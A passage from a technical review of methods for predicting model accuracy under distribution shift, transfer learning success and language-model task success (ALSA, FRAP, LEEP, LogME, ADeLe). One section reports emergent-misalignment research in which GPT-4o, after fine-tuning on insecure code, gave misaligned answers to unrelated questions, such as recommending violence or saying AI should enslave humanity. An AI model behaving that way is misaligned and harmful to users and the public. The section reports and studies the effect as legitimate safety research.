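Optimal transport has another problem, which explains correlations as low as −0.922. It assumes that the correct labels are about as frequent as before, but everyone in the new group is blond. Suppose 20% of people in the old data were blond. If a model correctly labels all 100 men in the new group blond with full confidence, its estimated accuracy is 20%, because the matching assigns 80 of them to "not blond". A model that labels only 20 of them blond, also with full confidence, matches the old frequencies exactly and gets an estimate of 100%, although its true accuracy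 is 20%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to a method not designed for this.

To find out whether small groups are hard in themselves, they used PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. They tested one category at a time, such as dogs, with five methods that don't need examples with different right answers. Each of these groups also has a single right answer, but isn't defined by a strong spurious correlation. The methods worked again, with average correlations between 0.637 and 0.786 across the categories. The correlation for thresholded confidence was above 0.7 in every category.

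This supports the idea that the spurious correlation is the cause, but PACS also differs from CelebA in other ways. Weakening the link between hair colour and sex in CelebA's training pictures and rerunning the test would check this more directly. The CelebA figures are also noisy because they come from 30 models and 180 photographs. With that many photographs, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of nearly 4 points, which could easily change the order of models with similar accuracy.

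A model's pretraining may also matter. On PACS, three of the four best methods, all except agreement, ranked models better when the models had started from CLIP, which learned from captions, than from pretraining on ordinary labelled pictures. Yu and colleagues think that models that start from CLIP may be less overconfident.

### A good ranking can hide a bad percentage

The new office wants to know whether its system will be right on 84% of documents or 69%, and a ranking doesn't show that. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a model would classify research papers from different years. Estimates from thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.98 with the true accuracy, so they ranked the years almost perfectly, but they were wrong by 25 points on average. Difference of confidences had the same correlation and an average error of under 2 points.

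Liu and colleagues developed a method, ALSA, that uses information lost when a classifier converts its raw score for each class, called a logit, into a probability. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the scores is lost. A single confidence threshold also doesn't account for the fact that a system may be reliable at 70% confidence for one class and not for another.

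ALSA places a number of reference points, called anchors, among the logits of the old data. Each anchor has a position, a strength, which is positive where the system tends to be right and negative where it tends to be wrong, and a reach. The influence on a new input is

sum over anchors of strength × exp(−reach setting² × distance²),

much like the bumps used earlier to estimate density. (A larger setting makes the influence fade faster.) A standard S-shaped curve turns this sum into a probability that the answer is right, and the average over all new inputs is the estimated accuracy. If an input is too far from every anchor, ALSA assumes that the system is guessing, which is a crude way of allowing for inputs outside the support.

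The table gives average errors in the estimated accuracy, in points.

| New data | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Optimal transport | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 2.7 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 with artificial damage | 7.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Amazon reviews, a different mix of groups | 2.2 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
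| Office objects from other image sources | 34.5 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| Research papers from other years | 1.7 | 25.3 | 5.9 | 1.1 |

ALSA's main advantage is that it avoids very large errors. It did clearly worse on two of these six data sets. Accurate estimates also don't guarantee a good ranking. For another model on the research papers, ALSA's average error was 2.1 points, compared with 5.9 for difference of confidences, but its correlation with the true accuracy was only 0.46, compared with 0.85.

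### Asking a second model

These methods all rely on the system's own output, so their estimates can be off when the system is confidently wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, also use a foundation model, meaning one trained on very broad data. They mainly use CLIP, which compares a picture with the name of each class. Their method, FRAP, first rescales CLIP's scores so that its probabilities are as close as possible to the system's on the new data. It then blends the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the picture, and measures how well the system's answer fits the blend. It then applies a threshold from the old data, as in average thresholded confidence.

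Suppose the system gives a picture of an indoor dog a 90% chance of being a cat. If CLIP gives "cat" 80%, the fit is 0.78. If CLIP gives "dog" 80% instead, the fit drops to 0.56. With a threshold of 0.7, FRAP would count the system's answer as an error only in the second case, even though the system is equally confident in both.

Li and colleagues compared the errors of several methods on 18 image test sets. The average error was 12.3 points for plain average confidence, 12.7 for difference of confidences, 8.5 for thresholded confidence, 7.7 for optimal transport, 6.7 for its thresholded version and 6.5 for FRAP. Thresholded confidence had about a third less error than difference of confidences, a much smaller gain than the two- to fourfold one in its original paper. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, its average error was 12 points in this comparison but between 1 and 5 in the ALSA tests.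 Li and colleagues included models saved partway through training, which may account for some of the difference. An error rate published for one set of models does not reliably predict the error for another.

FRAP's lead over the next best method is small, and it was best on only 6 of the 18 test sets. Most of its gain came from the CIFAR collections. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was off by 12.4 points, while difference of confidences was off by 2.0. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random numbers, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, which means that much of the method's accuracy doesn't come from CLIP. They acknowledge that FRAP depends on how well the foundation model performs on the new data, and a general model may do poorly on tissue slides, for example. They also didn't test FRAP on groups like CelebA's blond men, where a second model's predictions could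 help most.

### Ranking places instead of models

Sometimes the model is fixed and we want to predict where it will do badly. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) studies this for text classifiers. In some of the tests, a language model sees examples of a classifier's right and wrong answers from one city or product category, then predicts which answers will be wrong in other cities or categories. Counting the predicted errors gives an estimated accuracy for each one.

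When the task was to spot offensive language in tweets from 15 American cities, the best assessor, Gemma-3-12B, ranked the cities with an average correlation of 0.635. The same assessor scored −0.015 on Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, where Llama-3.1-8B did best at 0.392, followed by a simple linear model based on word pairs at 0.346. Both language models are small, and stronger ones might predict errors better.

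Rammouz and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much the true accuracies vary. The standard deviation of these accuracies was 2.8 points across the cities but only 1.5 across the product categories, so small errors in the estimates were enough to change the order. When they artificially widened the gaps between places, the correlations rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

Even the order of the cities is partly due to chance. There are about 14,000 tweets in all and fewer than 1,000 per city, so a measured accuracy of 81% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A perfect forecast of the underlying accuracies would therefore still rank some cities with similar accuracies differently from the measured order.

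## Can transfer to a new task be predicted before training on it?

The methods described so far estimate how a finished model will do on new inputs. But people often take a model trained on one task and train it further on another, which is called transfer learning. An office with only 500 labelled letters might start from the document system, which can already read pages, and train it to sort letters by department. The office can retrain just the head, the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into answers, or it can fine-tune the model, which usually means adjusting the whole network.

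The earlier training can also make the result worse, which is called negative transfer. Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, measure the effect of the earlier task as

(error with the earlier task − error without it) / error without it.

If the letter sorter gets 20% of letters wrong without the earlier training and 15% with it, the result is −25%. If it gets 24% wrong with the earlier training, the result is +20% and the transfer is negative. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible case of negative transfer. On three sets of abdominal scans, models trained only on the scans did slightly better than every model that was first trained on something else, although the training set-ups differed.

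Trying every available model would show which is the best starting point, but it is slow. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning one model on one set of aircraft photographs took 161,000 seconds, or nearly two days, including the search for good settings. The three predictors below are much faster. Unlike estimates based on a system's confidence, they all need some labelled examples of the new task.

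### Comparing tasks by fingerprint

Task2Vec describes a task by the parts of a fixed network that matter for it. The fixed network, called the probe, has already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Achille and colleagues retrain only its head on the task's labelled pictures, then calculate how strongly its answers depend on each weight w in the rest of the network. This quantity is the Fisher information,

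F(w) = average of [d log p(y | x) / dw]²,

where x is a picture from the task and y an answer drawn from the network's own probabilities. If a small change in a weight hardly affects the answers, F(w) is close to zero. Averaging F over the weights in each filter, a small pattern detector inside the network, gives a list of numbers that is equally long for every task. This list is the task's fingerprint.

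The distance between two tasks is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their fingerprints, after each number is divided by the sum of the two fingerprints' numbers in that position. For example, if the probe has only two filters and the fingerprints are (4, 1) and (1, 4), dividing gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The cosine is 0.32/0.68 = 0.47, so the distance is 0.53. Identical fingerprints have a distance of 0.

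Achille and colleagues used this distance to choose among "expert" networks, most of which had been trained on ImageNet and then on a narrower task, such as telling rodent species apart. In one test, with 50 tasks and experts from two collections of species photographs, choosing the expert with the closest task led to 42.5% more errors than choosing the best expert. A network trained only on ImageNet made 30.2% more errors than the best expert, so ignoring similarity worked better. The researchers suggest that the experts trained on very similar tasks had often learned something too simple to transfer well.

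They therefore subtract a credit for the complexity of the old task:

score = distance from old task to new task − 0.15 × distance from old task to a trivial task.

Lower scores are better. An old task at a distance of 0.30 from the new one and 0.90 from the trivial one scores 0.165, so it ranks ahead of a closer but simpler task at distances of 0.20 and 0.10, which scores 0.185. The correction cut the excess errors from 42.5% to 10.0%. In a more varied test, the plain distance already led to fewer excess errors than the ImageNet network (40.3% against 75.7%), and the correction reduced the excess to 29.2%.

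### Predicting the new labels from the old model

Task2Vec compares tasks and takes no account of how good a particular model is. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, instead run the old model on the new examples and check how well its old answers predict the new labels. Suppose the document system gives each document a probability of being an invoice or a contract, and the new task is to send documents to the accounts or legal department. The office has four labelled examples:

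| Document | Right department | Probability of "invoice" | Probability of "contract" | LEEP's probability for the right department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | Accounts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Legal | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Legal | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The "invoice" probabilities add up to 2.0, of which 1.6 comes from accounts documents. The estimated chance that an "invoice" belongs to accounts is therefore 1.6/2.0 = 0.8. In the same way, the chance that a "contract" belongs to accounts is 0.4/2.0 = 0.2. For document 1, the probability of accounts is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the other rows follow in the same way. The score is the average logarithm of the last column:

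LEEP = (1/n) × sum over documents i of log [sum over old classes z of P(yᵢ | z) × θ(xᵢ)_z].

Here θ(xᵢ)_z is the probability that the old model assigns to class z for document i, and P(yᵢ | z) is the estimated chance of the right new label given that class. The LEEP score for the four documents is −0.39. A perfect score is 0, and a model that gave every document even odds would score log 0.5 = −0.69. The names of the old classes don't affect the score, so a system that confidently labeled every accounts document a contract and every legal one an invoice would still score close to 0.

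Nguyen and colleagues drew 200 new tasks from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Each task used 2 to 100 of those classes. LEEP's correlation with accuracy after transfer was above 0.94. But tasks with more classes are harder, and LEEP also tends to fall as the number of classes rises. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, therefore ranked such tasks by counting their classes. On tasks from CIFAR-100, counting reached a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for LEEP. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP's correlation fell to 0.30, so much of its apparent success could come from differences in the number of classes.

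### Evidence for a linear model

LEEP also depends on the old classes having something to do with the new ones. LogME avoids this by using the old network's internal features. It asks how well a simple formula, a weighted sum of the features, would explain the new labels. Choosing the single best set of weights would reward overfitting, since with enough features some formula fits almost any labels. You and colleagues therefore average over all possible weights w:

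evidence = ∫ p(w) × p(labels | features, w) dw,

where p(w) says how plausible the weights were before anyone saw the labels.

Suppose only four sets of weights are possible and all are equally plausible. With one network's features, the labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under the four sets. With another's, they have probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The second network has the best single fit, but the first has more evidence, with an average probability of 0.4 against 0.3. In the real calculation by You and colleagues, p(w) is a normal distribution centred on zero. They choose its width and the amount of noise in the labels to make the evidence as large as possible, then take the logarithm of the evidence and divide by the number of examples. With several classes, they repeat this for each class, coding the labels as 1 or 0, and average the results. The integral has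 an exact solution, so the whole calculation took 50 seconds for the aircraft photographs.

The LogME paper tested its score with ten ImageNet networks on nine new data sets. It measured success with a rank correlation that gives the most weight to the best models, and LogME's lowest correlation was about 0.5. By the paper's estimate, a correlation of 0.5 means that the higher-scoring of two networks is the better one about 75% of the time. On a data set of textures, which have little in common with ImageNet's classes, LEEP had a negative correlation, while LogME still did reasonably well.

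### The winner changes with the benchmark

Other papers reached different conclusions about which score is best, and Agostinelli and colleagues investigated why. They ran 715,000 comparisons, varying the pool of old models, the new data set and the way of judging the rankings, and checked whether the scores still ranked in the same order when one of these changed. For tasks that require labelling every pixel of a picture, the rank correlation between the orders was 0.23 when the new data set changed and 0.60 when only the pool of models changed.

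The predictor that won most often also depended on the kind of choice. For choosing which data set to start from for pixel labelling, LogME was best in 56% of comparisons, and a variant of LEEP that groups features into clusters was best in 4%. For choosing a network design to classify whole pictures, the variant was best in 73% and LogME in 17%. A predictor picked because it had won in one of these settings would usually not have been the best in the other.

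More recent work suggests that even the best-performing scores may add little. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) examined the standard benchmark, in which predictors rank eleven ImageNet networks for each new data set. It compared several predictors with a fixed ranking that ignores the new data and runs mostly from larger networks to smaller ones. The figures are rank correlations weighted towards the best models.

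| New data | LogME | LEEP variant | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Textures | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Food | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Pets | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The fixed order relies on this leaderboard's usual ranking, so it might do worse with other networks. It is still the baseline a predictor has to beat, like the unadjusted estimate in earlier sections. When Singh and colleagues kept only one network from each family, to make size less informative, every predictor fell below 0.6 on all but two of the data sets. A network's lead in LogME also didn't indicate how much more accurate it would be. On the pet photographs, the same LogME gap of 0.09 between two networks could correspond to an accuracy difference of 0.5 or 2.5 points.

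Transfer is harder to predict for medical images because labelled examples are scarce. Claßen and colleagues scored models for eight medical data sets, repeatedly drawing small samples of the labelled images. For breast ultrasound, LogME ranked a model trained on blood cells first on four of the five samples and last on the other. LEEP ranked the same model last every time. On all eight data sets, the predictors' scores agreed poorly with the results of fine-tuning, even when the predictors had all the training images.

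The predictions were poor partly because the results themselves were noisy or nearly tied. The blood-cell model ranked third, sixth or tenth after fine-tuning, depending on which breast images it was trained on. The breast test set has only 156 images, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, and several of the models were closer together than that. When the new task was to classify blood cells, every model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, so the choice of model hardly mattered.

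Some results are better. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) found that LogME ranked models for surgical video reliably, while the other scores it tested were of limited use or misleading. But it covered only two data sets, and the outcome depends most on the new data set.

### Attempts with language models

People usually fine-tune a language model for one purpose and use it for others too, so they need to know how the training will affect those other tasks. Similarity of subject predicts this poorly. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) found that fine-tuning on one data set could improve or damage performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, often contrary to what the tasks' subjects would suggest.

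Similarity inside the model doesn't reliably predict whether training on one task will help or hurt another, either. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports that training a model to predict one numerical property of materials often improved its predictions of another, perhaps because both draw on the same internal representation. Training on tasks with symbolic answers, such as the type of crystal, rarely improved the numerical predictions. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), however, training on one task generally made the model worse at another, and more so when the two relied on the same parts of the network. Freezing the shared parts during training recovered some of the loss, which suggests that the overlap helped cause it.

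Transfer also depends on the model's size. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) looked for groups of tasks in which training on any one improved all the others. The largest such group had nine tasks in a model with 32 billion parameters, while the largest groups of mutually helpful or harmful tasks in smaller versions had three or four. Transfer results from a small model may therefore poorly predict transfer in a large one.

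Task2Vec's fingerprints don't carry over directly either. Language models are often fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds to them the product of two small matrices, B and A. Many different pairs have the same product, just as 2 × 6 = 3 × 4. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that a Fisher fingerprint of B and A would depend on which pair is used, even though the model behaves identically.

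Two newer predictors were designed for language models. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The method identifies the features that fine-tuning is likely to shift and measures how they relate to other subject areas. The resulting score correlated with the actual changes in performance at above 0.7, which leaves up to about half of the variation unexplained. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines a description of the training data with measurements from a short trial run. It predicted performance more accurately than extrapolating from the early part of training, but all of the roughly 1,300 runs used the same 7-billion-parameter model.

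### Emergent misalignment

All these methods predict scores on tasks that someone has thought to measure. In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues found a change that few people would have looked for, in work that *Nature* published in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press note, the original model rarely wrote such code, but the trained one did more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. Some answers recommended violence, and one said that AI should enslave humanity.

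The questions differed from the coding task in both subject and form, so anyone forecasting from similar cases would have predicted the original model's rate on such questions, which was zero. The researchers selected the questions, so the 20% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Nature Asia reports that the effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

The effect is now called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour caused by fine-tuning, where both the questions and the misaligned content of the answers are outside the training subject. The increase must not simply reflect a loss of ability. A model fine-tuned on code would not count if it only inserted faulty code into an answer about philosophy or started to produce nonsense.

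Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in general, though how it spreads remains unclear. Later experiments fit this idea. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models after harmful fine-tuning in medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 questions outside those subjects eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers, respectively, were misaligned. Fine-tuning also raised the probability of misaligned answers written by the medical model, relative to good answers, in 50 of 50 cases for the finance model and 49 of 50 for the sports model.

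A model can learn a general tendency even when its training data require only a narrow one. One proposed explanation is that the general tendency is easier to learn. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog's account of the research, reports that the general solution fits the training data better than the narrow one and withstands disturbance better. It also says that safety experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the effect.

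The tasks may be similar in a way that their subjects don't reveal. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in partly the same directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. It also found that the model's activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. If this holds up, a forecaster could at least identify the questions most at risk of misaligned answers before training the model.

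Ordinary similarity still has some effect on transfer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment carried over strongly between subjects within the same kind of task, but weakened more sharply when the kind of task changed. This was true of all three models tested, two of which have 7 and 8 billion parameters.

How often the effect occurs is less clear. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and suggests that smaller models don't develop it reliably. This is hard to reconcile with the results for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, unless the training data or test questions explain the difference. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow data sets. Earlier training had made one of the four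 much less misaligned before fine-tuning but gave it little protection, so a good score before fine-tuning is weak evidence about the score afterwards.

The length of training may be a more useful warning sign. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Developers can therefore test saved copies of the model on unrelated questions during training, but the choice of questions matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which tested eight open models on 13 data sets, found that models with the same rate of misaligned answers on a standard set of questions could misbehave in different ways.

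## Can a language model's success on an unfamiliar task be predicted?

Most people use a language model by writing instructions, without training it further. Their task may not be in any test set, and they want to know beforehand whether the model can do it. Its average score on other tasks is a poor guide. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, tests labelled "reasoning" differ so much in difficulty that the same model can score above 90% on the easier ones and below 15% on the harder ones.

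An assessor uses a description of each question to predict whether another model will succeed on it. Many assessors use the question's text or its embedding. ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) instead describes how difficult a question is and what makes it difficult. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

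### From a question to a forecast

GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, for example of the natural sciences or of everyday life. The other two cover what makes a question harder without requiring more ability: volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, which reflects how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or online. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

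A written rubric defines every level and gives three examples of each. On the knowledge scales, the levels run roughly from primary school to postgraduate study. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) should be able to answer a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

One example from Zhou and colleagues is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated it 5 for knowledge of the applied sciences, which include medicine, and 4 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It rated the question 3 for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality, 2 for quantitative reasoning and volume, and 0 for spatial reasoning and social understanding. These ratings don't require knowing the right answer, so a new question can be rated straight away.

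The researchers next measure the abilities of the model whose success they want to predict. The model answers all the rated questions, and for each scale the researchers plot its success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. Its ability on that scale is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 on the scale for knowledge of the natural sciences.

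To keep other demands from interfering, a question counts towards a scale only if none of its other ratings is higher. The medical question therefore counts only towards applied science. The rule is imperfect because a model that knows enough medicine but fails for lack of some chemistry still gets a lower score for applied science.

Unlike an average score, an ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama-3.1-405B was right on 62% of the questions behind its natural science curve. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The curve resembles the one in the skill-and-difficulty model that Recht and colleagues used to explain why classifiers' scores lie on a line. But ADeLe takes a question's difficulty from its ratings, so it can assign one to a question that no model has tried, unlike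 methods that infer difficulty from how many models fail.

Abilities and ratings are enough for a simple forecast. If a is the model's ability on a scale and d is the question's rating, one can estimate the chance that the model meets this particular demand as

1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

The medical question demands level 4 in natural science, and Llama-3.1-405B's chance of meeting that demand is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 57%. If its ability in applied science were 4, its chance of meeting the question's level-5 demand in that area would be 27%. Zhou and colleagues combine all 18 chances and the chance of a lucky guess in an average that gives extra weight to the lowest values, since one serious gap is often enough to cause a failure. For two demands with chances of 90% and 10%, this average is 35%, while the ordinary average is 50%.

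The main forecasts come from a random forest, which skips the abilities and learns directly from the ratings and the model's past results. The forest consists of many decision trees, each of which puts a new question through a series of tests, such as whether it is rated above 4 for applied science and then above 1 for volume, to place it in a small group of similar past questions. If one tree puts the medical question in a group of 60, of which the model got 33 right, that tree's estimate is 55%. The forest's forecast is the average of all its trees' estimates. This method resembles nearest-neighbour prediction, except that the past questions are matched by their demands and may be about a completely different subject.

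The forest is more accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.84 over the models tested, compared with 0.76 for the best version of the simple formula.

### How well do the forecasts carry over?

The rated collection contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on it: six from OpenAI, from the early Babbage-002 to GPT-4o and o1, five of Meta's Llama 3 models, and four small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. They trained a separate random forest for each model.

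They also trained two assessors that use the wording of the questions. One is a forest whose input is the average of the question's GloVe embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so word order has no effect. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model they fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

The table shows the average AUROC of each assessor, with the calibration error in brackets. To calculate this error, the researchers sorted forecasts into ten bands by predicted chance of success and averaged the gaps between predicted and actual success rates. The averages give more weight to models that answered more questions correctly.

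| Questions to predict | Forest with demand ratings | Forest with word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings rank questions no better than the fine-tuned model does, although their probabilities are better calibrated. They rank questions better than the fine-tuned model when the task is new, and the gap is larger when the whole benchmark is new.

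The figure of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks because the questions come from tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the questions in one task and 30% in another of the same size. An assessor that gives every question its task's average accuracy has an AUROC of 0.85, even though it can't tell which questions within either task the model will get wrong. This may partly explain why these results look so much better than those in PredictaBoard, where most assessors hardly improved on a constant estimate for questions from the same benchmark.

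An assessor can't do this with a new task, because its training data doesn't include the task's average. But the training data may include similar tasks. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, supplies 14 of the 63 tasks, one for each subject area, so a forest can be tested on physics questions after training on chemistry and engineering questions. Chlorine was a misleading test of the materials models because their training data likewise included similar elements.

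Leaving out whole benchmarks is stricter, but some similar benchmarks still remain. The 20 benchmarks come from nine sources, and one of these, TimeBench, accounts for six benchmarks about time. Three of those six are meant to test reasoning about the order and dates of events. The 0.747 figure may therefore be too high for a task unlike anything in the collection.

The embedding forest's AUROC of 0.480 is slightly worse than guessing. For GPT-4o it was 0.398, so the forest tended to rank the questions backwards. The test's design may have contributed to this. Suppose there were only two benchmarks, and a model scored 90% on the first and 40% on the second. An assessor that learned only the average of its training data would predict 40% for the first benchmark, after training on the second, and 90% for the second, after training on the first. Its pooled forecasts would then be in the wrong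 order. With 20 benchmarks the effect is much weaker, but it still pulls a poor assessor's AUROC below 0.5.

Good calibration over the whole collection also doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any one benchmark. If the forecasts are 10 points too high on one benchmark and 10 points too low on another, the errors can cancel in the overall calibration figure. Somebody who predicts the average score on a new task by averaging the forecasts for its questions could still be off by 10 points.

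### Which models are predictable?

The averages combine results that differ greatly between reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models, such as o1, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. This table gives the AUROC for some of the 15 models when the whole benchmark was new.

| Model | Share of all questions answered correctly | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama |
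|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.826 | 0.740 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.818 | 0.712 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 77% | 0.728 | 0.684 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 84% | 0.710 | 0.704 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B (reasoning) | 75% | 0.703 | 0.696 |

The ratings lead by about 0.1 for the two ordinary models, but by almost nothing for o1 and the largest of the R1-distilled models. Most of the advantage on new benchmarks therefore comes from a type of model that frontier developers have since largely moved away from.

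Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions. Even at level 5, the best models succeed fairly often, so a high rating is only weak evidence that they will fail. The scales stop at "5 or above", so a question o1 can barely answer can get the same rating as one far too hard for it. They propose a second rubric that would spread these questions over levels 5 to 10. They also expect that a set of questions with a wider range of demands would make forecasts for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks, but they have not shown this.

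The problem is probably worse for newer and stronger models. Microsoft says that reasoning models such as o1 and GPT-5 show measurable gains over standard ones, but its account gives no separate figure for how predictable GPT-5's successes are. On the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites other researchers to contribute results for more models and ratings for more benchmarks.

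Public accounts of the work contain stronger claims. In AlphaGalileo's press release, *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, one of the researchers says predictions for new tasks are around 90% accurate. Microsoft gives about 88% for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. These figures are close to the preprint's AUROCs for the two models on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87. If the public figures come from those AUROCs, they aren't accuracies and don't apply to new tasks.

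A real accuracy figure would also need a baseline. Because o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, someone who always predicted success would be right 84% of the time without identifying any of its failures.

### What do difficulty ratings add?

Two questions can use almost the same words and differ greatly in difficulty. For example, the two multiplications that an embedding places close together would have different ratings for quantitative reasoning and volume. A legal question and a chemistry question share little vocabulary, but both may require postgraduate knowledge and several steps of logic. If a model's failures depend more on such demands than on the topic, its results on one question can help predict its results on the other.

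Accounting for a task's volume, or how much work it requires, helps separate failures caused by length from failures caused by difficulty. Suppose a model gets a simple addition right 98% of the time. In an exercise that requires ten correct additions, each addition is no harder, but the model will get all ten right only about 82% of the time (0.98^10) if its errors are independent. An assessor that attributed those failures to weak arithmetic would underestimate the model's accuracy on a single addition.

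To find out which ratings matter, Zhou and colleagues trained forests on some of them at a time. The figures are again average AUROCs.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| All except volume, atypicality and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| The six most useful | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only volume, atypicality and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

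Six ratings predict success on new benchmarks nearly as well as all 19. The six are unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences such as mathematics, logical reasoning, forming abstractions, picking out relevant information and judging the limits of one's own knowledge. Many of the 19 ratings rise and fall together in existing benchmarks, so a random forest predicts almost as well without most of them. The full set may still be better for explaining why a model failed.

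The last row is more surprising because its forest used only three features, none of which has to do with a question's subject. They are how long the question takes, how unusual it is and how easily one can guess the answer. For GPT-4o, this forest reached 0.741 on new benchmarks, the same as the language model fine-tuned on the full text for 300 hours. A model's success is therefore predictable partly because of the test's format. That part may not carry over to open questions people ask at work, which have no multiple-choice options.

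The ratings are fairly reliable. Five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good. It was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of the applied sciences, the scale on which the medical question got its highest rating. The researchers who rated the questions had helped develop the method, so outsiders might agree with GPT-4o less.

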